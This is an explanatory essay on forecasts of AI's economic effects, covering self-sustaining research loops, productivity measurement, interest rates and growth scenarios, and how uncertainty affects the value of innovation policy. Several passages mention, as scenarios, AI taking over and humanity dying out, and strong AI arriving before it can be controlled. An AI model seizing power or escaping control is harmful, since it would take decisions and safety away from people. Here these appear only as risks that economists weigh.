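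A growth model that uses a single factor for the recent acceleration in AI software could set it to about seven, from OpenAI's loss, about two, from Anthropic's index, or one, from the capability indexes that show no break. Economists faced the same problem with computer chips, where β was 0.2 or 2 depending on what they counted as a doubling.

AI progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, found that capabilities began improving faster on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. There was no acceleration on the fourth, where models had only five attempts and no outside tools. A new training method can produce a burst of progress, and the graph looks much the same whether human researchers or AI found it.

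### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The most important question for the long run is whether AI's contribution to research would keep progress accelerating even if the number of people and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic's doubled pace may not be one, because the company's computing power kept growing throughout.

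Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index raises the productivity of AI research. The acceleration sustains itself if productivity rises by at least 15% per point. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own), based on engineers' reports of how much faster they work. At 9%, research productivity takes eight points on the index to double, compared with five at 15%. Over those eight points, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas more than offsets the added productivity.

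On this estimate, AI speeds up research, but the effect would fade if nothing else grew. The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring, though, because the paper describes the calculation as rough and reports ample evidence that the return has been rising. But the 9% relies on self-reports, so the true return is lower if engineers exaggerate as the programmers in METR's trial did.

They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. None of this requires a new experiment. Anthropic evidently already has some of this information, since it redacted material on algorithmic progress.

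Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI systems against benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. AI could get much better at improving AI without getting much better at curing cancer. Checking whether the gains spread requires looking at research outside AI companies.

### Mathematics and ordinary research

AI can already solve some very hard problems in mathematics. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, as an example of AI speeding up research. Its other examples are AlphaFold and the coding tools that speed up AI research itself.

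Mathematics suits AI about as well as any field could. Suppose a model solves one problem in ten. If a computer can check the proofs, the nine failed attempts use little more than computing time. If each attempt were instead a drug candidate that cost $10 million to test, each success would cost about $100 million, and most of the time would be spent on trials. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so it avoids the slow physical steps that Benjamin Jones emphasises.

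Much other research has no automatic check, so somebody has to judge which findings matter and what to pursue next. Cunningham and colleagues note that if AI lacks this judgment, a shortage of people could hold back even AI research.

The published estimate for Anthropic may reveal little about such work, because it is based on scores on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers the link between these scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. If the scores start to grow twice as fast, the growth of research ability could therefore have increased by much more or much less than that.

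### Investment first, productivity later

In the wider economy, AI has so far had a much clearer effect on spending than on productivity. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, raising the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to add to overall inflation. AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use little or none. The effects on employment are small and mixed. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase began before generative AI spread.

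By simple arithmetic, AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) should be small at this stage. If AI saves a fifth of the cost of tasks that account for 5% of all costs, TFP rises by about 1%. Spread over three years, that adds a third of a percentage point to annual TFP growth, which routinely varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

The Federal Reserve economists nevertheless expect large and lasting gains. They regard AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Electricity and computers are the usual examples, and in both cases the gains took decades. At first, factory owners just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose substantially only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, each next to the machine it drove.

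*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this delay affects productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year. For three years, ten of them stop making things and work out how to reorganise the firm around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. In the fourth year, the ten return to their old jobs and the new methods raise everyone's output by 20%. The firm makes 120 units, so productivity appears to rise by a third.

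Both figures are wrong because the statistics missed a valuable asset, the firm's better way of working. They didn't count it as output while the firm was developing it in the first three years, or as an input when the firm used it later. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, roughly in the shape of a J. When the three economists corrected US figures for uncounted investment connected with computer hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

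The data centres can have a similar effect, even though statisticians count them. Capital receives about a third of income, so if new data centres raise the capital stock by 3% before firms have found much use for them, measured TFP falls by about 1%.

People could easily use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing number, since a technology that never pays off also starts with costs and no gains. The explanation needs evidence that firms are spending a lot of time reorganising. Most firms barely use AI, so many have probably not started reorganising. That leaves room for large gains later, but uncounted investment can't yet explain much of a disappointing number.

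### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. If someone asks a chatbot a legal question instead of paying a lawyer $300, the measured output of legal services falls by $300, even though the person still gets an answer. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, that household use of AI lies largely outside GDP. They don't assign it a value.

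Quality improvements also complicate measurement. Carollo and colleagues observe that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. If statisticians miss the improvement, they record the higher price as inflation and understate real output.

The problem is worst for research itself. National accounts generally value research at its cost, because most discoveries are never sold. If AI makes a proof or a protein structure a hundred times cheaper to find, the accounts may record a hundredth as much research. The discovery raises GDP only if it eventually helps somebody make something, and for pure mathematics that can take generations. Economists studying how a policy affects innovation would therefore see little of the early effect in GDP, even if it were large.

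### Two readings of the same data

Korinek and colleagues find that the muted effects on jobs and wages so far fit two interpretations. AI may change the economy only modestly, or a much more extreme change may have only just begun. The weak effect on productivity also fits both.

The data so far can't settle whether AI will bring modest or extreme change, because similar data would be likely in either case. Korinek and colleagues simulate scenarios ranging from modest to extreme change, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two futures are equally likely, and that a weak effect on productivity by 2026 has a 95% chance of occurring if the future is modest and an 85% chance if it is extreme. Seeing the weak effect should raise their probability of the modest future from 50% to only 53%.

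The measurements from AI companies are stronger evidence for fast change, but they are also consistent with a modest future. An extreme future would have to start with AI doubling the pace of AI research, but the same doubling could happen while slow physical tasks, cautious firms and missing data keep the rest of the economy growing at about 2% a year. AI could also speed up AI research for only a few years, until the easier ideas ran out.

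### Whether interest rates can tell them apart

Investors' expectations may help distinguish these futures even if past data can't. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose looking at long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in thirty years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to be richer also have some reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up, so rates should be high if investors expect AI to bring abundance or catastrophe. Long-term real rates were low at the time, and the three concluded that investors expected neither within thirty years.

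A standard formula for the real interest rate makes the argument more exact:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ.

Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and δ (delta) is the annual probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, δ = 0 and 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. It rises to 31% if growth is 30%, or if growth stays at 2% and δ is 28%.

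Investors are unlikely to be certain of either outcome, so it is more realistic to assume they assign some probability to each. The table shows the annual real return they would demand on a bond that pays out once, after thirty years. In the explosive case, growth is normal for ten years and then 30% a year. In the extinction case, humanity dies out before the bond pays. The return is 3% if neither happens.

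| Probability of the outcome | Return if the outcome is explosive growth | Return if the outcome is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% | 11.2% |

The two columns are almost identical because the bond is nearly worthless in both cases. After twenty years of explosive growth, everyone is so rich that the payment hardly matters to them, and after extinction nobody is left to receive it. But an innovation grant that brought strong AI forward by a year might be extremely valuable in the first case and disastrous in the second, and we could not tell from long-term interest rates which to expect.

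Interest rates are more useful for telling explosive growth or extinction from a modest future, but only if investors think one of those outcomes is quite likely. A 20% chance of either raises rates by just 0.8 percentage points. Government debt can raise rates by a similar amount, and so can borrowing to pay for data centres, even if the investors behind them turn out to be wrong about AI.

Some effects of AI could also push interest rates down. Workers who expect a machine to take their job have a good reason to save more, even if the economy is about to become much richer. Interest rates could therefore be low while many people expect rapid growth, if most people expect the gains to go to someone else.

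## The range of growth outcomes that forecasters consider

Neither the data so far nor interest rates can settle how much AI will change the economy, so forecasters have to rely on assumptions. Their forecasts range from almost no effect to an economy that doubles every year. Some of this spread arises because they measure different things. One author forecasts total factor productivity (TFP), another GDP growth in a particular year, and another the level of GDP. But most of the spread reflects real disagreement, which can occur even between economists who use the same formula.

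### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise TFP over ten years, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets out their inputs. Both papers multiply four numbers:

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of GDP from tasks AI can do, multiplied by the fraction of those tasks worth automating, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value.

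Acemoglu's inputs give

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.7%

over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's give

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8%,

or about 0.7 points a year.

All four of Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher than Acemoglu's, though none is more than three times as high. Because the inputs are multiplied together, these modest differences produce a forecast ten times as high. Changing only the share of GDP that AI can affect, from 20% to 60%, would raise Acemoglu's forecast to 0.2 percentage points a year.

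Present use of AI is consistent with either Acemoglu's forecast or Aghion and Bunel's. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the work people do and that people used it in about a tenth of those cases, or roughly 1.4% of all work. With slightly different definitions, Acemoglu's inputs imply that this share will be 4.6% after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%. Which forecast proves closer depends on how fast AI use spreads.

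The formula can't produce explosive growth whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, every task were worth automating, and AI eliminated all labour costs, a labour share of 57% would limit the rise in TFP to 57% over the decade, or 4.6% a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes and has no term for faster research, so a low result from it is not evidence against the feedback loops in other models.

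### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in September 2026. They use a similar calculation for AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), then add unemployment, investment and research. Here the "no-AI path" is an economy that grows by 2% a year.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
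| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI's share of work rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, which means doubling about every nine or ten months. The share only has to triple in the modest scenario.

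GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because firms that automate need more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The forecast therefore depends on how easily the economy can add capital. GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above the no-AI path if capital is hard to add, and 43% above it if investors supply any amount at the usual return.

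Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and say that nobody can yet rule any of them out. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because the model covers AI's effect on office and professional work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. They therefore give little information about the decades in which most of an innovation policy's effects would occur.

### Two models with an author in common

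Faster research contributes very little in any of these scenarios, raising the stock of ideas by 0.07%, 0.20% and 0.61% by 2030. Yet Anton Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues in which research automation leads to a singularity within six years.

The small effect follows from how the 2026 scenarios pay for research. Society spends a certain share of GDP on it, so when GDP is 32% higher, so is research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 2.86 (the value of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, converted to this model's units), the stock of ideas eventually rises by a factor of

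1.32^(1/2.86) ≈ 1.10.

Most of this gain takes decades to arrive, as in the earlier example of 10% more researchers. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

Davidson and colleagues instead model AI as doing the research directly, so better software leads to more research regardless of GDP. They also use much lower values of β for software and chips than for the economy as a whole.

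The two feedback loops have very different strengths. In the scenarios for 2030, 1% more ideas raises GDP by about 1%, which raises research effort by about 1%, which eventually adds another 0.35% to the stock of ideas. Each trip around the loop therefore adds about a third as much as the one before. The corresponding figure in the six-year simulation is 1.32, so each trip adds more than the one before.

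Korinek and colleagues leave out any effect of new ideas on AI itself. They assume a level of AI capability by 2030 and describe any gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into that assumption. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. So automated research may be the main cause of the 32% gain, even though it accounts for almost none of that gain in the model.

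The paper calls its estimates of the research effect "likely a lower bound", and Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought they might be too low. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

Growth could also be explosive even if research plays only a small role in it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and that doing all those jobs will be worth far more than automating research. This is plausible, but anyone estimating the effect of an innovation policy still needs to know what happens to research, even if research adds little to GDP at first.

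### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not." They are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, and accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100.

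Some forecasters think double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. These include that automation is fast, that it reaches the whole economy, including messy jobs that are hard to specify, and that people keep spending heavily on the things machines produce. If legal advice becomes almost free and people spend the savings on child care or on houses in popular cities, further progress in legal advice will hardly raise GDP.

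Someone also has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it, which they may not do if many customers have lost their wages. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the new value. AI also has to automate research so thoroughly that technology itself grows explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only 33%. But they are probably not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also help with messy jobs and with defending computers against attack.

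Double-digit growth also probably doesn't need all five. The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues reaches 15% growth with hardly any contribution from faster research in the wider economy. It does need very rapid progress in AI, so the weaker assumption that AI speeds up AI research might be enough for a few years of such growth.

Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate this implies. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Growth also takes time to speed up. If it stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income within the 15 years takes 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

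Converting a growth rate into a total rise in income is a good check on careless forecasts, because "15% growth" sounds much less strange than "eight times as rich in 15 years". But strangeness is weak evidence against a forecast. At 2% a year, income multiplies by about 20 in 150 years, which people in the 1870s would probably have found hard to believe. The plausibility of 15% growth depends mainly on whether an economy can build and reorganise that much within 15 years.

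### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money on this question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which five people agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. Because the bet measures growth from the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population.

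The side betting on fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000. At these four-to-one odds, it breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. By November, Moll's side and MacAskill's had raised their stakes at the same odds, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill, and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll.

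The 20% is not a consensus probability, because money is worth less to people who win it when everyone is already rich. If fast growth made the winners twice as rich as they would otherwise be, and so halved the value of money to them, they would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. This may not apply to MacAskill's part of the bet, since his winnings would go to charity. Likewise, a skeptic could accept the bet while thinking the chance was somewhat above 20%, because losing would hurt less in a rich world.

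The bet also tests a narrower claim than the article makes. If growth rose to 12% a year in 2030 and stayed there, Moll would win the bet even though the article would have been badly wrong.

### The case for much faster growth

Moll and Imas collect several forecasts from people who work on AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in one year during the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

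Musk's forecast for 2027 is much lower. The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports his prediction that AI could raise US growth to 4% that year, compared with a median forecast of 2.4% from Federal Reserve officials. Ordinary changes in spending could cause a forecast error as large as this 1.6-point gap, so we will learn little about the 2030s from the result.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) adds that he called the prospect outlandish. Anthropic's public guide gives $44.4 trillion for the extreme scenario, so Clark's figure is probably the same estimate rather than separate evidence. Clark points out that AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could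 speed up work on batteries and fuel cells. That would help with some physical bottlenecks in research, though not with long clinical trials.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give a fuller economic argument. They identify three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's:

- An economy can build more AI workers, so all of its main inputs can grow together. With better ideas as well, doubling the inputs more than doubles output.
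- The number of AI workers could rise very quickly.
- If AI takes over many tasks in a short time, output makes a large one-time jump, and a large jump within a few years means very high growth in those years.

They then consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Moll and Imas could agree with this, since they also accept that explosive growth is possible. The dispute is over how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

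History gives some support to both sides. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate in Asterisk, Matt Clancy warns that a growth model becomes less trustworthy the further one takes it from the conditions it was built to explain. Tamay Besiroglu replies that growth has sped up greatly before, after the arrival of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. Poorer countries catching up with richer ones have also had double-digit annual growth many times. They could copy existing technology, which the richest economy can't do, but their experience shows that people can build factories, roads and housing fast enough for output to grow at that rate.

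Epoch AI's GATE model suggests that very fast growth would not require full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to do closer to 50–70%. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, where AI takes part in 30% of work, growth is 15%. The two models therefore give fairly similar results for what would happen if AI took over nearly a third of the work in a few years. People who accept them can still make very different forecasts, depending on when they expect that to happen.

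Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI companies may extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, or believe what suits them. This could well be true, since software is unusually easy to automate and these people have a financial interest in high expectations. But people in AI companies also see unreleased systems and internal data that economists don't. Their forecasts of what AI will be able to do therefore deserve more weight than their forecasts of how quickly hospitals and builders will use it.

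### What surveys find

Most people surveyed expect less change than the AI companies do. EconoTimes reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, found that about 80% of each group it asked expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030. The institute's analysts say growth might stay modest even as AI improves, partly because earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to raise measured productivity. Shortages of energy and chips, trade conflict and ageing populations could also slow AI down.

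However, the question was about how the world would look, and somebody who expected the substantial scenario might give the same answer, because an economy 8% larger than expected would have the same streets and mostly the same jobs.

A *Financial Times* survey asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States about a longer period. Of these, 54% expected AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), written for the Chinese business site Huxiu. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point or five, so the result is better evidence of how widely the economists expected the gains to spread than of how large they expected them to be.

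In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. They then ran each person's answers through their model instead of asking people to forecast GDP.

The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path in 2030 and growth of 5.3% a year. The middle half of the results runs from 3% to 19% above that path. Anthropic's guide gives 10% for the typical respondent, probably because that figure comes from running the model once on the median answers instead of taking the median of everyone's results. About a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, according to the guide.

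The answers behind the median vary widely. 39% of adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will be. About 30% expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% expect it to cut the time at least in half. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, so the GDP figures leave out the 70% who were unsure about at least one. The figures also depend on the model, in which research plays almost no role. Someone who expects Nobel-level discoveries from AI may expect much more growth than the model calculates from that answer.

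### Stagnation, recession and catastrophe

Forecasts about AI usually compare normal growth with faster growth, but growth could also slow down. Global productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s, according to World Bank data that 冷眸 cites. If AI fell short of expectations and populations stopped growing, the long-run growth rate could fall towards the 0.3% a year that Clancy derives from Charles Jones's work, or lower.

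AI might prevent growth from slowing. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) describes a "business as usual" scenario by Jones in which AI is the next in a line of great inventions, each of which keeps growth steady until another comes along. In that scenario growth stays near 2% but would have been lower without AI, perhaps much lower, so a casual observer might wrongly conclude that AI has had no effect. Forecasts of AI's effect therefore depend on how much growth the forecaster would expect without it. Korinek and colleagues assume 2%.

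AI could also cause a recession by attracting too much investment. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect continued growth and most often expect the next recession in 2029 or later. They think a collapse in AI spending is its most likely cause. According to a *Business Today* report cited by EconoTimes, AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That contribution would disappear if the spending merely stopped rising. Such a recession could last a year or two and leave the long-run path of technology almost unchanged, so it would be a poor test of the larger forecasts.

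Few economic forecasts include catastrophe. Moneywise describes one exception, a set of four paths for US income per person to 2050 from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Income grows by 1.9% a year on the old trend. With a modest boost from AI, it grows by 2.1% a year for a decade, which is worth about $2,900 per person per year by 2050. In an "upside singularity" income explodes, and in a "downside singularity" humanity dies out. The same chart shows both singularities without probabilities, although they would matter far more than the modest boost.

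Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks. Such risks also don't show up in median forecasts. Someone who put the chance of ordinary growth at 60%, explosive growth at 30% and extinction at 10% would give a median forecast of about 2% growth, the same as someone certain of ordinary growth.

### The forecasts side by side

The table groups the forecasts by what they measure, because numbers in different groups can't be compared directly.

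| Quantity | Author and date | Horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth added by AI | Acemoglu (2024) | 10 years | 0.07 points a year |
| TFP growth added by AI | Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 10 years | 0.7 points a year |
| GDP compared with no AI | Korinek and colleagues (2026) | 2030 | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher |
| GDP compared with no AI | US adults' answers, run through the same model (2026) | 2030 | 8.6% higher (median) |
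| GDP growth | Federal Reserve median (2026) | 2027 | 2.4% |
| GDP growth | Musk (2026) | 2027 | About 4% |
| GDP growth | Korinek and colleagues (2026) | 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
| GDP growth | Moll and Imas (2026) | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% as a baseline |
| GDP growth | Amodei (2026) | No fixed date | 10–15% |
| GDP growth | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Coming decade | 30% or more |
| GDP growth | Douglas (2026) | 2030s | 100% |
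| Output | Davidson and colleagues (2026), one simulation | Within 6 years | Infinite |
| Income per person | Jones and Tonetti (March 2026) | 2060 | 13% above trend, or infinite |
| Income per person | Dallas Fed, modest path | To 2050 | 2.1% growth a year for a decade |
| Income per person | Clancy, drawing on Jones (2023) | Long run | 0.3% growth a year |
| Human survival | Dallas Fed, downside singularity | By 2050 | Extinction |

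Some of the rows can be compared by roughly converting TFP forecasts into GDP growth. Multiplying the TFP forecasts by 1.5 for capital deepening and adding ordinary growth of 2% gives GDP growth of about 2.1% a year from Acemoglu's inputs and 3% from Aghion and Bunel's. At those rates, GDP after ten years would be 23% or 34% higher than today. At 15% a year it would be four times today's level, and at 30% nearly fourteen times.

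Such conversions can also exaggerate the disagreement. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies nine published estimates to US GDP and finds a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, although one estimate was for world output and another was for productivity in 47 countries. The fastest estimates account for almost all of the gap, since even growth of 15% a year would take US GDP to only about $125 trillion. Leaving out a single extreme forecast could therefore shrink the gap by a factor of ten, but the remaining forecasts would still differ by tens of trillions of dollars a year.

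Further discussion may not bring economists and technologists much closer. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that the cause may be what they believed before they considered AI. Suppose an economist starts with a 1% probability of double-digit growth, because the richest countries have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A technologist who thinks more about the Industrial Revolution starts with 50%. If both then see evidence that is five times as likely if such growth is coming as if it is not, the economist's probability rises to about 5% and the technologist's to 83%. Both have interpreted the evidence correctly, but the gap has grown from 49 percentage points to 78.

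## How the uncertainty carries over to the difference between two paths

Forecasters can disagree about future growth and still agree about what a policy adds to it, because errors common to the paths with and without the policy cancel, as they did in the example where 10% more researchers raised technology by 3.1%. One might expect the same with AI, because strong AI will presumably have the same effect on growth with or without the extra researchers.

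An error that multiplies both paths by the same factor cancels out when the paths are compared. If AI made technology 50 times better in both worlds, the world with more researchers would still be 3.1% ahead. But this requires strong AI to arrive on the same date in both worlds and to raise technology by the same proportion regardless of its starting level. Either condition can easily fail, as the following illustrations show, using simple numbers that are not forecasts.

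### The same 10% in a world with strong AI

Suppose AI does 1,000 times as much research as people do, and the amount of AI research has nothing to do with the number of human researchers. Without the change, total research effort is 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 units. With it, the total is 1,000 + 1.1 = 1,001.1 units. The extra researchers now add 0.01% to the total instead of 10%, so the long-run gap in technology is

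1.0001^(1/3.1) − 1 ≈ 0.003%.

The lead that the extra researchers had built up almost disappears as well. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, A^3.1 rises in proportion to all the research done so far. If the research force has been growing by 3.1% a year, that total equals about 32 years of work by a force of the current size, and AI would do the same amount in twelve days. A gap of 3.1% when strong AI arrived would shrink to 0.1% after a year and about 0.01% after ten years.

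This holds only if the change doesn't affect how much research AI does or when strong AI arrives. If each human researcher directed 1,000 AI researchers, total effort would still be 10% higher and the gap would stay at 3.1%. If the extra researchers made strong AI arrive six months earlier, technology in their world would be about 2.5 times as advanced by the time the other world got AI. Ten years later it would still be 1.6% ahead, more than a hundred times the gap that remains when AI arrives on the same date in both worlds.

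Now suppose that better technology itself produces more research, fast enough for growth to become hyperbolic. A simple equation of this kind is

dA/dt = c × A^1.5.

If A starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year, c is 0.02. The solution is

1/√A = 1/√A₀ − t/100,

where A₀ is the starting level and t is the number of years. Technology becomes infinite when the right side reaches zero. Without a head start, A₀ = 1 and this happens in year 100. With a head start of 3.1%, 1/√1.031 = 0.985, so it happens in about year 98.5.

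| Year | A without the head start | A with the head start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.031 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.3% |
| 90 | 100 | 139 | 39% |
| 98 | 2,500 | 42,500 | 17-fold |
| 99 | 10,000 | Infinite | No finite value |

The world with the head start is always a year and a half ahead, but the amount of progress made in a year and a half changes.

If AI becomes very capable, errors that both worlds share no longer cancel. With an exponent of 1.5 in both worlds, the gap in year 80 is 17%. It would be 9% if the true exponent were 1.4 in both, and 174% if it were 1.6. With human researchers, much larger changes to the parameters hardly changed the gap.

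Real technology can't become infinite, so suppose the same physical limit stops progress in both worlds at A = 10,000, where 1/√A is 0.01. The world with the head start reaches this limit in about year 97.5, and the other reaches it in year 99. From then on the gap between them is zero, so the head start only gets the world to the limit about 1.5 years sooner.

The value of arriving early depends on how high the ceiling is. Adding up the extra technology over all years gives roughly 1.5 times the ceiling. That equals 150 years of today's technology if the ceiling is 100 times today's level, and 15,000 years if it is 10,000 times. An economist would therefore need to know the physical limits of technology to say what 10% more researchers are worth today.

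### Why the least certain case dominates the average

The usual response to this kind of uncertainty is to assign each case a probability and take the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth stays ordinary and the gap is 3.1%, a 9% chance that AI research shrinks the gap to almost nothing, and a 1% chance of hyperbolic growth. In year 98, the average gap is

0.90 × 3.1% + 0.09 × 0% + 0.01 × 1,600% ≈ 19%.

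The case with a 1% probability contributes 16 of the average's 19 percentage points. Raising its probability to 2% would nearly double the average, and ruling it out would lower it to about 3%. We cannot distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 2% with the evidence described so far, so the average mostly reflects a guess about the case we know least about.

In year 99 the hyperbolic gap has no finite value, and so the average doesn't have one either, however small the probability.

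A physical ceiling makes every individual outcome finite, but the average can still be infinite if nobody knows where the ceiling is. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that it is 10 times today's technology, a 1/4 chance that it is 100 times, a 1/8 chance that it is 1,000 times, and so on. The average ceiling is then

10/2 + 100/4 + 1,000/8 + … = 5 + 25 + 125 + …,

which grows without limit. Physics presumably rules out everything beyond some point in this list. But each term is five times the one before, so the last term that physics allows would make up about four fifths of the total.

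The average may still exist if extra wealth matters less and less to people as they get richer. If every tenfold improvement in technology adds the same amount to well-being, the sum becomes 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which equals 2. So whether the average exists can depend on how much we assume people would enjoy being a million times richer.

It can also determine whether strong AI is worth building. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future of abundance with several in which AI takes over and humanity dies out. They regard a literal singularity as physically impossible, so all their growth rates are finite. They find that a planner acting for humanity, with a realistic level of risk aversion, would often choose not to develop such AI if the risk of extinction couldn't be reduced to zero. This result can reverse only if well-being has no upper limit, because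 a sufficiently good future can then outweigh the risk of extinction.

### When the direction of the effect is unknown

More research can also do harm. It might bring forward dangerous technologies, a possibility Clancy weighs in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. It might also lead to strong AI before anyone knows how to control it.

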